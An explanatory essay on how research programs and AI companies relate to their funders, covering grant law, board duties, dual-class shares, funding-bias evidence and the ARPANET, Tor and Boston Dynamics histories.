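# Whether research programs can shed their early funders' priorities, and what protects safety commitments from funders

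## What it means to shed a funder's priorities

A research program's funder is anyone whose money the program depends on, whether a donor, a government agency, an investor, a lender, a corporate owner or a large customer. Funders pay for reasons of their own, and the people running a program often come to want something else. The computer network ARPANET was first funded by the U.S. Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). It grew into a civilian internet, which the National Science Foundation took over from ARPA, as the network operator Merit recounted in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019). OpenAI, a developer of AI systems, began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By October 2025 it worked through a company in which Microsoft held roughly 27% and staff, former staff and other investors another 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

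ARPANET's engineers and users stopped pursuing an early funder's aims. At OpenAI, the founders and first donors set the aims, and the question is whether later funders, who wanted a return on their money, could make the organization abandon those aims. Both cases depend on whether the people responsible for a program can refuse the people paying for it. A program therefore sheds a funder's priority only when it stops pursuing the funder's aim in its actual work, which takes more than a change of subject, and keeps the power to go on refusing.

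Shedding a funder's priority can be a loss, even if it looks like liberation in a case like ARPANET's, because the early priority can itself be a safety commitment. A safety commitment is a stated promise to limit, delay or check the development or use of a technology because of its risks. OpenAI's founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that would spread AI as widely "as is possible safely". Its backers included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The commitment was weak, since it rested on the word "safely", with no test of what was safe and nobody to enforce it. Still, it was an aim of the first funders and worth keeping. Four years later OpenAI said it would need billions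 of dollars for computing and staff, and it began taking money from investors.

A legal arrangement strong enough to hold an organization to its safety promises could also hold it to a weapons program. Similarly, a laboratory with enough freedom to stop working for the Pentagon can also disregard its founders' cautions.

### What each kind of funder can demand

A program can receive money in several legal forms. In the United States, the funder's rights under each form are usually roughly as follows, though a particular agreement can add to them or take some away.

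| Form of funding | What the funder can lawfully demand | What the funder can do in a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Work on the stated purpose, and an account of the spending | End the award on the grounds its terms allow |
| Research contract | Delivery of the work the funder ordered | Withhold payment or cancel under the contract |
| Donation | Respect for any written restriction on the gift | Very little, if the gift came without restrictions |
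| Share | A portion of any profits paid out, and a vote if the share carries one | Vote against the directors, sell the share, sometimes sue |
| Loan | Interest, repayment and compliance with the loan's conditions | After a default, demand early repayment or seize whatever secures the loan |
| Outright ownership | Almost anything lawful, through the choice of directors | Replace the directors, or sell or close the program |
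| Purchase | The product or service as agreed | Enforce the agreement or buy elsewhere |

Any of these funders can also decline to renew its funding, usually without needing a special legal right to do so. A program with only one funder is exposed to this risk regardless of its legal arrangements.

Of the larger sums, grants seem to give recipients the most freedom, and Congress intended federal grants to give them some. Under a 1978 law, now in the U.S. Code (2021), an agency uses a grant when it wants to support a public purpose, is not buying something for the government's own use, and does not expect "substantial involvement" in the work. If it does expect to be substantially involved, it uses a cooperative agreement, a distinction the Department of Energy's *Grants/Contracts Differences* also draws. For purchases, the agency uses a procurement contract. So a physicist with a grant can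 generally choose her own methods within the project she proposed, while a contractor builds what the agency ordered.

But her freedom has a limit, which has become more important lately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination* section, an agency may end an award if the recipient breaks its terms or both sides agree, and the recipient may end it by sending written notice with its reasons. Where the law and the award's terms allow, the agency may also end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". A grantee can therefore do what it promised and still lose the money because the agency's priorities changed. *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Education Department ended in-progress grants worth more than $2 billion in 2025, and that courts often objected. The Trump administration cut off hundreds of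 grants that year, including some for school counselors and other mental health services.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now wants to widen that power. In May 2026, OMB and 41 other departments and agencies proposed a rule that would let an agency end an award whenever it decided that doing so was in the agency's interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Before discretionary grants were awarded, senior appointees would also check that they "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. The law firm Wiley, in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, traced the new termination clause to "termination for convenience", the government's right to cancel a procurement contract even when the contractor has done nothing wrong. If the rule takes effect, a federal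 grant will be about as easy to cancel as a procurement contract, and the distinction between supporting research and buying it will protect a program much less.

Congress has blocked the rule with a clause in a stopgap spending act, as the National Association of Counties reported in *Congress passes short-term funding bill* (2026). The block lasts only through December 11, 2026. According to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, the National Science Foundation has dropped from its draft policy the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal, while other agencies are writing parts of the rule into theirs.

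### Boards and their duties

Shareholders and owners rarely give orders to researchers directly. They work through the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive of a company or charity and approves its largest decisions. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on behalf of the organization and not for their own gain. In an ordinary company, directors owe that loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, and the shareholders elect the board.

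A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may take in more than it spends, but it must put the surplus toward its stated purpose, and its directors owe loyalty to the organization and that purpose.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The public benefit has no priority over the other interests (Practical Law, 2020). A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Members of the public who stood to gain from the stated benefit have no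 claim against the directors for neglecting it. The form therefore gives a board legal room to put safety ahead of profit, but in most circumstances it gives about as much room to put profit first, so the outcome depends heavily on who picks the board.

### Votes without profits, profits without votes

An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on profits, but lawyers can separate the two. Control rights are legal powers to make decisions, such as electing directors or vetoing a sale, and a person can hold them without any claim on profits.

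Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, each with an equal claim on profits. The founders hold 400 voting shares, the staff hold 300 voting shares, and an investor holds 300 shares without votes. If the company pays out $10 million, the investor gets $3 million. The founders can elect the board on their own because they have 400 of the 700 votes, or 57%. If the investor's shares also carried votes, the payout would stay the same, but the founders' share of the vote would fall to 40%, and the investor and staff together could replace the board.

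Anthropic has gone very far in separating funding from control. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), some large holders, mainly business partners, own a class of stock with the same claim on profits as the public's shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google are among them, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Two other classes consist of a single share each, one held by the co-founders' company and the other by a trust of financially disinterested trustees. Neither share earns any money, but their holders together decide who sits on the board.

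OpenAI arrived at a similar split between ownership and control in a different way. After the October 2025 reorganization, its parent charity, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. But the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

Unequal voting rights among shareholders used to be fairly unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders usually benefit from this arrangement, but their control protects a safety commitment only as long as they want to keep it. An investor without a vote can still influence the company by refusing to join the next round of funding, and that refusal hurts more as the company's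 bills grow.

### Four tests for any case

A new mission statement, or a new logo on the grant paperwork, is weak evidence that anything has changed. Four questions do better.

1. **Did the work change?** The evidence is in what the staff build, publish and sell. For a program trying to hold on to a founding aim the question flips: did the testing, the limits or the delays carry on as before?
2. **Who pays now?** If the old funder still covers most of the budget, the program is refusing its aims on that funder's sufferance. A new funder loosens the old one's hold but brings aims of its own, so this question needs asking again after every large round of money.
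3. **Who can veto a return to the old aims?** Or, for a founding commitment, who can veto its abandonment? A good answer names a person or body and the legal source of the power. It also covers who appoints that body, because a safety committee that the chief executive can dissolve has no real veto.
4. **Did the change survive a costly conflict?** Somebody with power has to have wanted the opposite, and holding firm has to have cost something: a contract, a delayed product, an executive's job.

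A program can pass some of these tests and fail others. A university laboratory might drop military research and find a civilian sponsor, which passes the first two tests. But it has not secured the power to refuse military money if nothing stops the next director from taking it again. The 2025 education grants had a different problem, which was that the funder's aims changed while the recipients' work stayed the same. Recipients who wanted to hold the agency to its earlier aims had to turn to the courts.

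The fourth test probably deserves the most weight, since a program can pass the other three in years when nobody is putting pressure on it. It also most often has no answer. Many of the arrangements at AI companies are only a few years old, and for some of them the result is "unknown", which is different from a failure.

### The programs that left no story

ARPANET is famous because it worked. O'Reilly's *Moving to the Net* opens with Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, describing ARPA's method as finding good people, giving them a lot of money and stepping back. Those who do not do good things within three years "get dropped". Kay meant this as praise, and he credited the agency with 90% of the good things in computer science that he could think of. But a tally like his almost inevitably omits the dropped projects, because few people remember them.

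Well-known cases very likely make shedding a funder's priorities look easier than it is, because programs that fail are less likely to be written about. As an invented example, if 100 programs tried to drop a sponsor's aims, 80 collapsed when the money stopped, and historians later wrote up ten of the 20 survivors, a reader of those histories would see ten successes out of ten, though the true rate was one in five.

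With safety commitments, it is harder to tell which way the distortion runs. A company that went bankrupt because it kept its promises will probably attract little study, and so will one that quietly let a promise lapse before outsiders were paying attention. The record consists mostly of large companies and public fights. These cases can show how a veto or a contract clause worked in practice, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often one works.

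The grants that the Education Department cut off in 2025 would be a better sample than ARPANET for estimating the odds. The projects all lost money from the same funder in the same year, and someone could still find out which ones got other support and which stopped.

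## How a funder's priorities persist after the first grant

Funders can often enforce their priorities without canceling a grant. By the time a program wants to change course, the funder's money has usually shaped who works there, what they study, which machines they use and what they may publish. Some of these effects last after the money stops.

### Five channels of influence

A funder shapes research most directly through the choice of questions. When it offers money for a topic, it gets proposals on that topic, including some that researchers would not otherwise have written. It can get a similar result without setting a topic. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company picks from a varied pool the scientists whose views and methods already suit it, and then leaves them alone. They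 publish, win promotion and influence their field without having to distort any results, so the company's preferences can spread through people who never felt any pressure. A company can also pay for sound research on another cause of a harm linked to its products, as Coca-Cola did when it funded extensive work on sedentary lifestyles and obesity.

A grant also pays for staff and equipment, which are slow to change. Single pieces of equipment in biomedical laboratories routinely cost more than $100,000, according to economist Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), and specialized knowledge narrows the ideas that scientists look for. The funder pays for a laboratory and staff suited to its own problem, and years later the staff are still writing proposals that use the same equipment and skills. A group with a particle accelerator and thirty accelerator physicists will tend to propose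 accelerator experiments to any funder.

Contract terms that restrict disclosure or publication, such as a funder's right to approve papers, also leave gaps in the public literature. Scientists at technology companies generally work under extensive nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They cite four Meta employees who gave Congress documents to support an allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality devices. Meta has responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. University researchers also accept limits. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, describe publication agreements that constrain academic authors' independence as common in industry-funded trials. The gaps outlast the contract because later researchers cannot build on findings they have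 never seen.

A funder may also hold rights over the results, by owning the data or controlling the analysis. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, and in 123 of them only industry analysts handled the statistics. Whoever controls the analysis can choose which studies get a stricter statistical test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that the platform benefited people's well-being. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) When Meta and outside collaborators studied possible harms around the 2020 election, they used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of outcomes tested, which is good practice. A 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform had a p-value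 of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the team called it not significant, although it would have met the looser standard.

The last channel is dependence on renewal. Grants run for a fixed term, and researchers start thinking about the next application well before the term ends. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) cites earlier work that raised the concern that short projects push scientists toward quick, demonstrable results and away from uncertain ideas. Of the five channels, this is the only one that closes as soon as somebody else takes over the funding.

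### Dependence and imprinting

Two theories of organizations give these channels different weight. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organization needs money, materials and people that others control, and a supplier's power over an organization equals the organization's dependence on what the supplier provides. A program can also have power over its funder, since a funder that badly needs the program's product can't easily threaten it. Managers can reduce a funder's power by finding other sources of money.

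Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations take on the forms common at the time of their founding and often keep them long afterwards, an idea known as organizational imprinting. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik broadened the idea in a 2013 review, arguing that an organization can go through several brief, sensitive periods, in each of which it picks up features of its surroundings that persist when the surroundings change.

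The theories make different predictions when a new funder replaces the old one. Suppose a health foundation takes over the entire budget of a radar laboratory from a defense agency. Resource dependence theory predicts that the laboratory will move to health research within a few grant cycles, because the foundation is its only funder. Imprinting theory predicts that radar engineers will keep running the laboratory, look for medical problems that suit their instruments, and readily return to defense work if the agency comes back.

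Imprinting is the more hopeful theory for a founding safety commitment because, if it dominates, the founders' early hires and habits may protect the commitment for some time. If resource dependence dominates instead, a later investor who supplies most of the money will gradually weaken it. Both effects could also operate at different speeds, and then it would matter a great deal how long the people the founders hired stay.

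### How much money it takes to move a scientist

Myers studied what happened when the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) set money aside for particular topics. He scored how closely each request for applications matched a scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied. From this he estimated that NIH would have to offer about four times the funding to move a scientist one standard deviation further from past work. The abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

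One standard deviation is a small step. For a scientist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers's examples of likely next projects include a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Similarity to past work mattered far more than the size of the award. The effect on a scientist in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times the effect on one at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

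Myers's estimate concerns the decision to apply, while Mancuso and Broström studied what scientists published afterwards, using 21 targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They measured how similar each scientist's papers were to the text of the call, then compared winners, losing applicants and matched scientists who had not applied. As expected, applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster than losers, which suggests that the award itself added little. Mancuso and Broström had proposed that writing an application gives people new ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if they lose. Some applicants may also have been moving toward the topic already, or may have found the money elsewhere.

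They also report Myers's finding that scientists who won targeted NIH grants published close to the requested topic at first, then drifted away within a few years. This fits resource dependence, since the influence faded with the money. It fits imprinting about as well, if the scientists' training had shaped them more than the grant did. Neither study is a good test of a founding funder, who pays for the first staff and equipment when there is no earlier work to return to. The switching costs that Myers measured discourage scientists from taking up a new funder's topics, but they would also keep them on an old funder's topics long after that funder had gone.

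### Sponsors and findings

A funder can affect what researchers report without influencing their choice of topic. The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined it in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which included 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

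| What the studies reported | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies (95% interval) | Papers combined | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable results on efficacy | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 studies with other funding favored a product, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The interval for harms is so wide that the true effect could be in either direction.

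Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that those checks do not catch. Part of the gap may have a cause other than bias, such as companies mainly paying for trials of products they already expect to work. But that would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (a risk ratio of 0.83).

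Adding a second funder may help somewhat. Among the 409 heavily cited trials, results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because heavily cited trials tend to be successes.

The evidence on AI research is thinner, and mostly covers how many papers companies fund and how often those papers are cited. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% reached a high citation threshold, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one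 another slightly more than they cited other work. These results don't show that company money changed any findings, because companies may pick researchers whose work would have attracted attention anyway.

The 9% also understates how much AI researchers depend on companies. It leaves out support that papers do not acknowledge, and disclosure is patchy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists five of a prominent 2024 policy paper's seventeen authors as having undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. A university group with a public grant may still need a company's data and computers. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), this dependence makes universities vulnerable.

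### Did military money redirect science?

Historians have argued about a much larger case. In "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), Paul Forman traced the funding of American physics from just before the Second World War into the 1950s. According to an MIT lecture by the historian David Kaiser (2020), budgets for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years. In 1949, 96% of the money came from defense-related agencies, a category in which Forman included the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the nominally civilian body responsible for nuclear weapons. Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, but it was far too small to replace the military as a funder, and by 1954 the defense-related share had risen to 98%.

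Forman concluded that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy", believing they were choosing their own problems while military sponsors drew the field toward work that served national security. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990. In the working-paper version of his reply, *Cold war and hot physics*, he agreed that defense-related agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but he described the result as a diversification of physics. Quantum electronics and microelectronics, which had direct military uses, flourished, and so did high-energy particle physics. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* summarized Kevles as arguing that most physicists welcomed the change and were not at all unhappy about contributing to national security.

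The two historians agree about who paid, so their dispute depends on what physicists would have done without that money, which budget figures cannot show. The physicists' contentment does not prove Kevles right, since a funder can redirect people who are happy to change direction. If anything, their willingness makes the funder's priority harder to shed, because nobody inside the program is trying to resist it.

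Wang's own case partly supports Kevles. In 1957 Stanford physicists asked three federal agencies for $78 million to build a two-mile electron accelerator, and justified it almost entirely by its value to high-energy physics. Privately they preferred the Office of Naval Research, a military funder, because it tended to leave universities more autonomy than the AEC did. The AEC resisted a plan for joint funding and offered to pay alone, on condition that Stanford accept tight financial management and that the White House issue a broad policy on high-energy physics. Both conditions concerned money and politics and left the scientific questions to the physicists. Still, the proposal advanced partly because the White House wanted to demonstrate American scientific leadership after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

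Naomi Oreskes found stronger evidence of redirection in oceanography by looking for questions that scientists did not get to pursue. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), she concludes that U.S. Navy funding did affect the content of the science, according to reviewers Watkins and Ohnesorge, who call her case careful and compelling. The Navy needed to know the shape of the seafloor and the properties of the water its submarines moved through, and its money helped transform the study of plate tectonics and deep ocean circulation.

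Marine life was a lower priority for the Navy. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed looking for giant squid with *Alvin*, a Navy-funded research submersible. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* suggests that scientists could have had their first glimpse of the animals much sooner. The summary of the book in IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, describes lasting "domains of ignorance" alongside the new knowledge. Without the Navy, there might have been no *Alvin* to ask for. But the example shows how equipment can keep research tied to a funder's priorities, since the Navy's needs still came first when other scientists saw a use for the submersible. Some of the defense laboratories later tried to break that tie by finding other sponsors or separating from their universities.

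### What it costs to refuse

A simple model helps to compare the ways of resisting a funder. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. A program has an annual budget *B* and gets a share *s* of it from one funder. If that funder left, the program could replace a fraction *r* of the lost money. The funder threatens to leave unless the program drops a safety commitment, and the program's leaders put the probability that it would carry out the threat at *q*. The expected cost of refusing is then

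*q* × *s* × *B* × (1 − *r*)

With a budget of $100 million and an even chance that the threat is real, the cost varies as follows.

| Share from the funder (*s*) | Fraction replaceable (*r*) | Expected cost of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 25% | $22.5 million |
| 60% | 75% | $7.5 million |
| 15% | 25% | $5.6 million |
| 15% | 75% | $1.9 million |

The cost of refusing a funder is proportional to the funder's share of the budget multiplied by the fraction of that money the program couldn't replace. If the share falls to a quarter of its old level and the fraction falls to a third, refusing costs one-twelfth as much.

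This is a simplified version of resource dependence that leaves out imprinting. It assumes that the leaders want to refuse, which they may not if they became leaders because of the funder's early money. It also assumes that each lost dollar does the same harm no matter how many are lost, although a program that loses 45% of its budget at once may not survive.

If the leaders would give up as much as $10 million to keep the commitment, they give in when refusal costs $22.5 million and refuse when it costs $1.9 million. So one way to protect the commitment is to lower the cost of refusal by bringing in more funders, building reserves or becoming harder for the funder to do without. Having many funders helps less if they tend to leave together. Four investors with 15% each who all follow the same lead are as dangerous as one with 60%. A computing supplier can be hard to replace even if its share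 of the budget is modest.

Another way is to **change who decides**. A board whose members own no shares and draw no bonus might be willing to give up $30 million for the same commitment, so it would refuse even in the worst row of the table. The program would still lose the money, and if the loss forced it to close, that might also defeat the purpose the board exists to protect. An independent board can therefore accept a loss the program would survive more easily than one that would close it.

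The remaining option is to **penalize breaking the commitment**. If abandoning it would cost the program $15 million in damages, the leaders' total incentive to keep it would be $25 million, enough to outweigh the $22.5 million cost of refusing. But they will discount the penalty if they doubt that anyone will enforce it. If they see an even chance of enforcement, the penalty adds only $7.5 million, the total falls to $17.5 million, and they give in. Enforcement requires somebody with both the legal right to act and a reason to use it. The public lacks that right in a Delaware public benefit corporation, so someone else must be able to enforce the penalty.

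## Defense-funded programs that found other sponsors or separated

A program can refuse its funder more easily once another sponsor is willing to pay. During the Cold War, the U.S. military paid for so much American research that other sponsors were often hard to find. ARPANET, the anonymity network Tor, and the robot maker Boston Dynamics all started on defense money and eventually came to depend mainly on other sources. In 1969, students at MIT and Stanford demanded an immediate end to weapons work at two large laboratories, and both universities gave them up in response. Also in 1969, Congress passed a law limiting the research that the Defense Department could fund.

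### How ARPANET became civilian

By 1966 ARPA was paying for expensive computers at universities across the country. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, wanted researchers at one site to be able to use the machines at another. The popular story that ARPA wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack confuses this project with separate work at the RAND Corporation. Still, ARPA could justify the expense on military grounds, since commanders would also need to share data between distant computers. The network's first four sites were three universities and the Stanford Research Institute, according to a timeline from DARPA, as ARPA is now called.

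ARPA funded experiments and did not want to run a communications service indefinitely. In the early 1970s it approached the telephone company AT&T about taking over the ARPANET, but AT&T declined. In 1975 the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's own communications, became the operator. The network's first transfer therefore brought it closer to the armed forces, and the new operator was stricter about who could connect.

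In January 1983, every computer on the ARPANET had to adopt TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets different kinds of networks exchange data. Later that year, the Defense Communications Agency split the network in two. According to McGill University, military sites moved to a new network called MILNET, and the part that served universities and other researchers kept the ARPANET name. The agency wanted to keep its working traffic away from a network full of students and experimental software.

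NetForecast's *Fortieth Anniversary of an Internet Milestone* says that splitting MILNET from ARPANET "unshackled the research community from DoD restrictions". This is the recollection of one participant, a veteran of BBN, the firm that built ARPANET, and the Defense Department was still paying for both networks. The military network also benefited from the split. In the late 1980s, Perry and Blumenthal expected in *The ARPANET and the DARPA Internet* that MILNET would reach more than 250 nodes within a year.

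The second sponsor was the National Science Foundation (NSF). ARPANET mostly connected institutions with defense contracts, which left out most computer science departments. In 1981 NSF began funding CSNET, a network for those departments, and ARPA allowed it to exchange traffic with ARPANET. NSF then planned a larger network, NSFNET, to link its supercomputer centers. In 1985 NSF decided that NSFNET would use TCP/IP, and that a university taking NSF money for a connection had to open that connection to all qualified users on campus, whatever their field.

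NSFNET's backbone, the main lines that joined the regional networks, started running in 1986, and a much faster version followed in 1988. Universities moved their traffic to it, and ARPA closed the old, slow ARPANET in 1990. NSF barred most commercial traffic from its backbone, so companies built their own. According to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2025), the rapid growth of those commercial services prompted NSF to shut down its backbone in 1995.

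NSF's 1985 decision probably did more than the others to make the network civilian. NSF brought in new money and many users with no connection to defense, whereas the 1983 split had only separated two groups of users who shared a funder.

ARPA did not resist any of this. It had tried to give the network away a decade earlier, it published the TCP/IP rules for anyone to use, and it funded a version that universities could get cheaply with Berkeley's Unix operating system. It also gave up very little, because the armed forces had MILNET. In the mid-1990s DARPA set out to adapt internet technology to the battlefield, where an army cannot count on cell towers or server farms, and that work produced several military communications systems. Military work continued with its own budget, and the civilian network no longer had to serve military aims.

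### Tor and the Navy's need for strangers

In the mid-1990s, Paul Syverson, Michael Reed and David Goldschlag at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory devised onion routing, which wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relays. Each relay removes one layer and can identify only the computers immediately before and after it, so no single relay can connect the sender with the destination. The Navy wanted its people to be able to use the internet without revealing who they were.

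If only the Navy used the relays, anyone who saw traffic coming out of them would know that it came from the Navy. The laboratory needed outsiders' traffic to hide its own, and it could attract those users only with a tool they trusted and could inspect. Syverson worked with two MIT graduates, Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, on a new version called Tor. The public network started in 2002 with openly licensed code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, began funding the work in 2004, and in 2006 the developers set up a nonprofit, the Tor Project.

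The U.S. government kept funding Tor after the project left the Navy. In 2012 the government supplied 80% of a $2 million budget, according to Wikipedia's article *The Tor Project*. The Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials* reports that the government's share was 53.5% in fiscal year 2021–22 and 35% in 2023–24, when total revenue was $7.3 million. The government's contribution still rose in dollars, from about $1.6 million in 2012 to almost $2.6 million in 2023–24. Tor became less dependent on the government without having to refuse its money, because funding from other sources grew faster.

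Most of the money also now comes from a different agency. About $2.1 million of the 2023–24 total came from the State Department's bureau for democracy and human rights, which paid for work on getting past internet censorship in China, among other projects. The Tor Project emphasizes that it wins this money in competitive bidding and that its own people design and control the projects. That is probably true, but a funder can still influence research by choosing the questions. Tor's developers and the State Department both want to defeat Chinese censorship, and the accounts cannot show which other projects Tor would have taken on if someone had offered to fund them.

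This arrangement came under strain in 2025, when U.S. funding for internet freedom abroad was "effectively gutted", according to TechRadar's *Forget big donors* (2026). The Open Technology Fund, one of Tor's regular funders, went to court after losing its federal grant. Tor still spent $1.93 million in federal awards in the year to June 2025, according to a copy of the federal audit listing in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 409129* (2026). The government's share of Tor's revenue for that year is not yet known, because the latest full accounts the Tor Project had posted by November 2026 were for 2023–24. The Tor Project's 2026 crowdfunding round raised more than $200,000, which was divided among a range of privacy and anti-censorship projects. The total was less than a tenth of the government money Tor received in 2023–24.

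Newer funders have also brought disputes. Mullvad, a Swedish company that sells a privacy service, provided about 19% of Tor's income in 2023–24. In October 2026, after one of Mullvad's co-founders made a political donation, some of Tor's supporters called for an end to the relationship. Tor decided to continue the technical work and pause joint promotion. *A statement on the Tor Project's relationship with Mullvad* (isabela, 2026) justifies the decision by the benefits to Tor's browser. It also mentions "detailed financial analysis and scenario planning", so Tor evidently considered what ending the relationship would cost. Nobody had accused Mullvad of trying to change Tor's work, but dropping a funder that provides about a fifth of the budget is expensive whatever the reason.

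The closest thing to a real test of Tor's independence came from the National Security Agency, which was trying to break Tor while another part of the US government paid to strengthen it. In "Tor Stinks", a presentation leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2013, the agency conceded that it would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time. This is decent evidence that the funding had not given the government a backdoor, at least not one the NSA knew about. It does not show whether Tor would have resisted a funder who threatened to cancel its grants, and no such threat is publicly known.

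### Boston Dynamics under three owners

Marc Raibert, an MIT professor who studied legged machines, founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. DARPA paid for its best-known early robot, BigDog, which could carry a soldier's load over rough ground. The NZ Herald reported that the company won $140 million in contracts from the Defense Department and its agencies between 2000 and its sale to Google in 2013. Google earned $300,000 from defense work over the same period.

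CIO's *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* reports that Google said it would honor the robot maker's existing military contracts but did not plan to become "a military contractor on its own". Some campaigners told the NZ Herald they worried that owning a military supplier might make defense work hard for Google to resist. The military also lost interest in its largest project with the company. The Marine Corps tested a bigger robotic mule and shelved it in 2015, mainly because its loud engine would give away the marines' position.

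Google sold Boston Dynamics to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which in 2020 agreed to sell 80% of it to the Korean carmaker Hyundai. In July 2026 SoftBank exercised an option to sell Hyundai its remaining 9.65% (Nam, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, 2026). Hyundai's affiliates and its chairman held the rest. Hyundai plans to have Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, sorting parts in one of its factories from 2028. Boston Dynamics remains unprofitable, and a senior Hyundai executive said that a stock market listing in 2027 was unlikely (KSL, *IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*, 2026). In October Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist for Amazon's Alexa, became its chief executive (Pearl, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, 2026).

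In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers publicly pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or support others in doing so. Robert Playter, then the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, gave a commercial reason as well as the ethical one. He told Axios that for the technology to be accepted, "the public needs to know they can trust it" (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022).

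The pledge is narrower than it looks. The companies wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves (Ventresca, 2022, *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the pledge did not rule out working with armed forces. The group had earlier noted that another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, makes tanks.

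Enforcement is weak as well. A few months before the Chinese manufacturer Unitree signed the pledge, one of its robots was filmed firing a weapon, according to Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022). A Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted the gun. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* prohibits using the four-legged robot as a weapon and voids the warranty if a buyer does so, but losing the warranty would do little to deter a buyer willing to arm the robot.

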